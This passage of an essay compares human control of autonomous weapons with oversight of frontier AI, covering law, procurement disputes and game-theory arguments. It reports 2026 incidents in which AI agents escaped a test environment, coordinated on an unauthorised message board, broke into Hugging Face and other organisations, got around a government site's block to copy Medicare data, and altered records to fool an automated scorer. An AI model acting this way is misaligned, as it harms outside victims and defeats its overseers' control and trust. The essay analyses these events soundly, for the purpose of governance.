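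Anthropic's argument for staying in the race is also reasonable. If a careful company falls far behind, it has less influence on industry standards and can no longer study the most capable models. Without it, the remaining companies might be less careful on average. But almost any company can believe that it is more responsible than its rivals, so companies can use this argument to loosen their commitments far more than safety requires.

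The main objection is that a careless rival is easy to find. Suppose ten developers can build high-risk models, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing one without comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 65%, compared with 27% for three developers. As more companies reach the frontier, a clause that any one of them can trigger comes to permit weaker safeguards almost all the time.

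States have used similar conditions with narrower triggers. Some reserved the right to use poison gas if an enemy used it first, and soldiers could see and feel such an attack. A company may be responding to another developer's commercial release, and the company itself decides whether that developer's safeguards are comparable. Its employees also know that they could ship sooner if they found that the safeguards were not comparable.

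A release clause can also lower standards permanently. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to restore its former safeguards if the rival improves. In a repeated game, a rival has less reason to return to a rule if the other side will not improve in response. Anthropic's appendix is better here, because it commits the company to match competitors when it has strong evidence that they are careful.

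A narrower clause could require an outside evaluator to confirm the rival's conduct, and could let the company loosen only the safeguards that put it at a disadvantage. The loosening could expire after a set period, such as six months, unless the evaluator found that the rival was still not following a comparable rule. These conditions would make loosening slower and more embarrassing, and a company losing customers every week might reject the delay.

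## What governments can require of every company, as lawmaker and as buyer

A government can require a safeguard by law, which stops companies from loosening it whenever a rival does. Rival states can only bargain with each other over autonomous weapons because no authority governs them all, but a legislature can bind every company in its country, including the careless ones. Governments also buy AI, however, and in 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer limits.

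### How a penalty changes the choice

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep human review of their AI agents. If both keep it, each earns 3. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage and accidents become more common, so each earns 1. If only one drops it, that company earns 5 and the other earns 0. The government then introduces a fine of 3 for dropping review.

| Choices | Earnings without a fine (A, B) | Earnings with a fine of 3 (A, B) |
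|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A keeps it, B drops it | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| A drops it, B keeps it | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both drop it | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

Without the fine, each company earns more by dropping review whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 1. The fine makes keeping review more profitable whatever the other does, as would any fine above 2, because 2 is the most a company can gain by dropping it. The companies don't have to trust or inspect each other, since only the regulator needs to know who is complying.

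The regulator has to catch offenders, and the fewer it catches, the larger the fine must be. If it catches half of them, the fine must exceed 4, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 20. Auditors can raise the odds of detection for decisions that leave written records.

Now suppose B is a foreign company that the fine cannot reach, and it drops review. A still keeps review, because earning 0 is better than losing 2, but it would have earned 1 without the law. A therefore has a reason to lobby for repeal, and its government may worry about losing an industry, so the pressure to defect now falls on lawmakers instead of A.

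The lawmaker need not give in, because its interests differ from the company's. If human review prevents accidents that would do the public 3 units of harm, the country gains from the law even though company A loses 1. A government can also fine any company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. This gives foreign companies that want its customers a reason to comply, but it doesn't restrain a rival state that uses a model only at home.

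### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps the police, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone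 acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it lists what the person must be able to do. It still sets no minimum time per decision. A recruiter who handles 500 applications in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, even if the software makes its recommendations easy to override. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 covers the recruiter's software but not an autonomous military drone.

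Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the secret training run in the earlier example. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer might use human oversight to reduce a risk, but these duties don't specifically require a person to approve a training run or an agent's actions.

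The maximum fine for breaking either set of duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. If skipping a safeguard would earn that company €500 million, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was at least 42%.

Article 14 is still untested. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Systems for uses such as hiring and policing now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. It also argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Competition therefore helped delay the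 one set of duties that explicitly requires human oversight, though it was only part of the reason. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover how developers use models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. This partly fills the gap left by rules that apply only at release.

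The California law also requires a company to follow its own framework. However, the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully stop reviewing its agents' work after changing the framework to allow this.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has adopted an audit law. An audit can show that a company followed its procedures, but a company whose procedures let agents work unsupervised could still pass.

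The fines are small relative to a large company's revenue. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fines.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, partly to prevent hacking, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to check the monitoring and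 the internal team, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review the findings and make sure problems are fixed.

These commitments put people in charge of the monitoring but do not require anyone to approve an AI agent's actions. They also have no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the two-company example, if the only penalty for breaking a promise is embarrassment worth 1, a company that drops review while the other keeps it still ends up with 4 instead of 3.

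Two months later, on 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on a timetable with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then too. In early December, it was too soon to know whether the companies would meet these deadlines.

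Binding rules may follow. In October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report to him. Its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has already told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

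The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If it treated a broken safety promise as deceiving customers, even a voluntary accord could gain some legal force. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

### The Pentagon's demand

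A government can set conditions as a customer without passing a law. It could refuse to buy AI from any company that lets its agents work unsupervised. In 2026, the Pentagon instead acted against a supplier that wanted to keep limits.

Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

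Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

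Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander needs to know a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A democratic version of this argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but not a company's chief executive.

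This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The limits also gave Anthropic less control than the word "veto" suggests. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its model. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak.

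### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In the California case, the judge ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that this did not describe Anthropic. She noted that the Pentagon had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and had kept negotiating a contract afterwards. But she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

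On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. They thought it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

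The earlier refusals are weak evidence. They apparently concern the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's point about training is more serious, though it applies to every supplier's model. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves before delivering it, so the model could refuse an order even if the company never changed it again. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The California judge had used the same phrase to explain why Claude was no riskier than its competitors.

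The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The California judge thought it wanted to punish a critic, while the appeals court thought it was responding to a rejected contract term. The appeals court's reading is worse for a company that wants to keep a safeguard, because under it free speech law would give the company little protection.

For now, Anthropic is shut out of much defence work. The California ruling permanently blocks the first designation, but the second is still in force, and National Law Review advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive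 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who took the business

Anthropic kept its two limits, though doing so could cost it far more than the contract was worth. The company gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Here the government made it expensive to keep a safeguard, the opposite of what a government did in the two-company example.

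Other suppliers will have noticed how Anthropic was treated. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

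OpenAI itself took some of the business. Within hours of the February deadline, it announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, including human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. The contract language OpenAI published is looser. It permits all lawful uses and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and Trump ordered it to do so in June.

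It is unclear how much revenue moved from Anthropic to OpenAI or anyone else. The Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's technology, and in August the government was still discussing how it might use the company's Mythos model in sensitive settings. A supplier with a clearly better product may therefore have some bargaining power, though in this case not enough to save the contract.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" sets no limits beyond those in law. If Congress passed the Senate committee's proposal to require human judgment over autonomous weapons, that limit would apply to every supplier's contract, and no company would lose business by insisting on it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference here (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

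## Differences that limit what the weapons case can teach

If Congress mandated human judgment over weapons, that would not prove that a similar law for AI companies could last. The two fields differ in who gets hurt when control fails, how well people can judge what they oversee, how many businesses would profit from dropping oversight, and what the law already requires.

### Friendly fire in 2003

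When people lose control of a weapon, the victims are often civilians. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, covers three cases in which crews shot down airliners, killing 764 people in total: an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one near Tehran in 2020.

Weapons can also kill the user's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires unless an operator stops it.

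In the first incident, the software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification system had failed without its crew noticing, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British defence ministry listed those procedures and the crew's training among the key factors in the shootdown.

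*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a precaution that commanders then added. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself, so he did not realise he was taking the last step before a shot. A launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

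The Air Force then withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This did little harm, because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. If it had, the crews would often have had too little time to get permission.

Other changes were slower. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator control. The Army added checks and taught crews to question the software. But crews made similar mistakes in a 2006 test of upgraded software. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews changed jobs before they became proficient.

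The Army had strong selfish reasons to prevent friendly fire but corrected only some of the causes. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

### When the developer is among the victims

A company that loses control of a very capable AI system might suffer along with everyone else. If so, it has a selfish reason to keep human oversight, whatever its rivals do.

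Suppose skipping human review would earn a company $100 million but add one percentage point to the chance of a serious accident. If the accident would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the company's expected loss is only $20 million, so it gains by skipping the review even though the total expected loss, including its own, is $520 million. If the accident would instead destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion, the company's expected loss is $10 billion, so it should keep the review even if every rival skips it.

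This reasoning persuades only people who take the risk seriously. A manager who thinks that skipping review raises the chance of destroying the company by only 0.005 percentage points will see an expected loss of $50 million and skip the review.

A manager who accepts the risk but thinks that a rival will cause the disaster anyway still has a reason to be careful. If the rivals together have a 4% chance of causing it, the company's care lowers the overall chance by 0.96 percentage points. Even if they have a 90% chance, its care lowers the overall chance by 0.1 points, which is worth $1 billion to the company.

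### What the 2026 incidents cost, and whom

The incidents of 2026 did much less damage than that, but they show how the harm was divided. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack.

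OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The company says no customer data was affected, though the pauses that followed delayed its research. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

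OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six affected. It adds that two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern.

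The third case began in June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. A government website blocked its access to some data, so it got into an old portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health system, and copied unpublished figures and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the figures were totals without personal information. OpenAI reported the intrusion by emailing a general address that officials checked once a day.

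| Where the agents broke in | When | When the developer realised | When it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had already announced the breach |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | Mid-June | 11 August | 10 September |

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates for Anthropic and adds that the company suspended all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first signs of a problem.

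In all three cases, outsiders bore part of the harm and the developer noticed too late to prevent it. Self-interest affected what the companies did afterwards, since both stopped valuable work, but it had less effect beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The US military had similarly known about its faulty identification equipment.

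OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can see such incidents as ordinary security failures with modest damage. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare intrusion both minor and unacceptable. On balance, the danger to the developer makes human oversight of frontier AI somewhat easier to sustain than control of weapons, but mainly at companies whose managers already take that danger seriously.

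### Whether people can judge what they oversee

A soldier with a clear picture and enough time can usually tell a tank from an ambulance. If he gets it wrong, others can examine the wreckage and find out what he hit. The Patriot crews had only symbols on a screen and a few seconds to decide, but they would have recognised a Tornado by sight, so better information would have solved much of their problem.

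They also had good reason to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot crews shot down two of them, or about one for every 20,000 missions. But the error rate was much higher among the cases in which Patriot fired. Only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas it defended, so two of the 11 engagements by US crews, or 18%, were friendly fire.

More time and better information may not help a person review the work of an AI system more capable than they are. Suppose an AI agent proposes new ways to train its successor, and 5% of its proposals contain a serious flaw. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flawed proposals reduces their share among those approved to about 1%. If the work is too difficult for the reviewer and they catch only 10%, the share is still about 4.5%, so their approval adds almost no protection, however conscientious they are.

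The 2026 incidents suggest that people can still understand what AI agents have done, at least afterwards. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and worked out why many of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI says that its current automated monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company had not been running its monitors on these tests, so the failure came more from not watching the agents than from being unable to understand them.

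According to Forlini, the agents also worked hard to alter the records of their own actions so that an automated scoring system would accept their answers. The same tactic could mislead people who review AI work from such records, whereas the Patriot software misled its crews only by accident.

People can oversee some work that they could not have done themselves. A simple program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, even if no human could have found the proof. Managers can also restrict what an agent can access without understanding its work, although OpenAI's agents got around such restrictions. Managers can't use either method to find out whether a new training technique will have bad effects two years later.

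AI companies have one advantage over armies because the people who build their systems work alongside many of those who use them. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces several military accidents to software that contractors developed with too little advice from the people who would operate it. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction for the timing error responsible, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

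But warnings may not reach the right people even within one company. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the agents' activity was.

This difference makes human oversight of frontier AI harder to sustain than control of weapons. It will matter more as models improve, because a company has little reason to pay for reviewers who can no longer find the models' mistakes.

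### Who profits from removing the human

An insurance company that uses AI agents to handle claims might have a clerk approve each payment. If it handles 10,000 claims a day and each approval takes three minutes, clerks would spend 500 hours a day on approvals, the work of about 63 people. At $40 an hour, the company would save about $5 million a year by letting the agents pay claims without approval. Banks, hospitals and shops could make similar calculations, and an AI developer whose agents need less supervision can sell to all of them.

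Far fewer organisations buy weapons than buy frontier AI. A treaty banning some weapons need not cost arms manufacturers much, since they could sell defences against those weapons, as *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* pointed out in 2020. The war in Ukraine has since created a large market for drones, so a ban might now cost manufacturers more, but their customers are still mostly governments.

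The civilian market also affects weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so armed forces can easily adapt civilian advances. A method that lets an insurer's AI agents work longer without human help might later let a drone do so too. Even a government that wanted to keep people in control of weapons would find it hard to stop companies from developing such methods for ordinary customers.

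A commander who waits for human approval may lose a battle, while an insurer that waits loses some money. Many businesses also want human oversight for their own protection. A bank does not want an agent to send $10 million to the wrong account, and it may pay more for one that asks first. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep human oversight in the products they sell. They have less reason to oversee agents inside their own laboratories, where the main benefit of removing the human is faster research, and that benefit may compound.

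An AI business is therefore usually less tempted to cut human oversight than an army at war, but the temptation is constant and many more businesses face it. On the whole, this makes oversight harder to sustain.

### What the law already requires

The law of war already protects civilians from attacks with any weapon, even if states never agree on a treaty about autonomous ones. With few exceptions, commanders must obey it even when the enemy does not. A state that stops requiring an operator's approval must still follow this law.

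The law of war has far fewer rules on how to build a weapon than on how to use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that no binding standards govern how states design, test or deploy military AI. Investigators can also find that nobody broke the rules, as they did after the Tornado was shot down. Still, they had rules to apply, and everyone agreed that somebody had to investigate.

Australia had no such starting point for the Medicare intrusion. The agent entered a government system without permission, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that this broke no current law. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

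Other laws apply to AI companies, including contract law, privacy law and the new rules in the European Union and some American states. None of them settles basic questions about an agent working inside the company that built it, such as how closely people must watch it or who is guilty if it breaks into someone else's computers. In Australia, companies have so far decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

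A company that drops human oversight today therefore faces less legal risk than an army that attacks recklessly. But a government can pass laws for companies without its rivals' agreement, and Australia has got further this way than states have in 12 years of discussing autonomous weapons. In November, about two months after OpenAI reported the intrusion, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It plans mandatory safety standards and incident reporting, and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI.

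These are still plans, and the government does not expect to pass the legislation until 2027. Infobae notes that the official announcement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model counts as out of control. The legal starting point makes human oversight of frontier AI harder to sustain, though governments could change that within a few years.

### What a single case can show

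Autonomous weapons are also only one case, and an unfinished one. The Pentagon has not published its new directive, and the Geneva talks continue until 2028. Some people think the record so far shows that restraint is futile, others think it shows that restraint is possible, and most of the facts fit both views.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that restraint is futile and that it is difficult but possible. Perhaps the chance that American officials would loosen their rules by 2026 was 80% on the first, pessimistic view and 50% on the second. Learning that they did loosen the rules should raise this person's confidence in the pessimistic view from 50% to about 62%. But the directive had also lasted for more than a decade. If the chance of that was 40% on the pessimistic view and 70% on the other, then both facts together bring the figure down to about 48%. This is close to where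 the person began, and slightly different guesses could push the result either way.

AI companies are not a fully separate test, because the same administration has loosened rules on both autonomous weapons and AI. If oversight weakened in both fields, a single change in American politics might explain it better than any general law of competition.

One case can still disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The destruction of the F-18 shows that requiring a person to act before a weapon fires does not always keep the weapon under control. The Air Force's response shows that armed forces can take authority back from an automatic system during a war, though in this case it gave up little by doing so. The directive's long survival indicates that a state does not always drop its rule as soon as it has capable rivals.

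Conclusions about how oversight fails are also fairly safe if each field has its own evidence for them. The Patriot crews trusted software that was usually right, and reviewers at a software company approved more changes without comment when their workload doubled. These findings would still matter if the Geneva talks produced a strong treaty in 2028, but they do not show how likely AI companies are to give up human oversight, or how soon.

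The claim that weapons talks are a "dry-run" for governing more powerful AI could hold even if the two cases turn out differently. Diplomats could learn from failed negotiations and reuse an inspection method or a definition in talks on AI. To test the claim, researchers would have to trace what negotiators carried over from one set of talks to the other.
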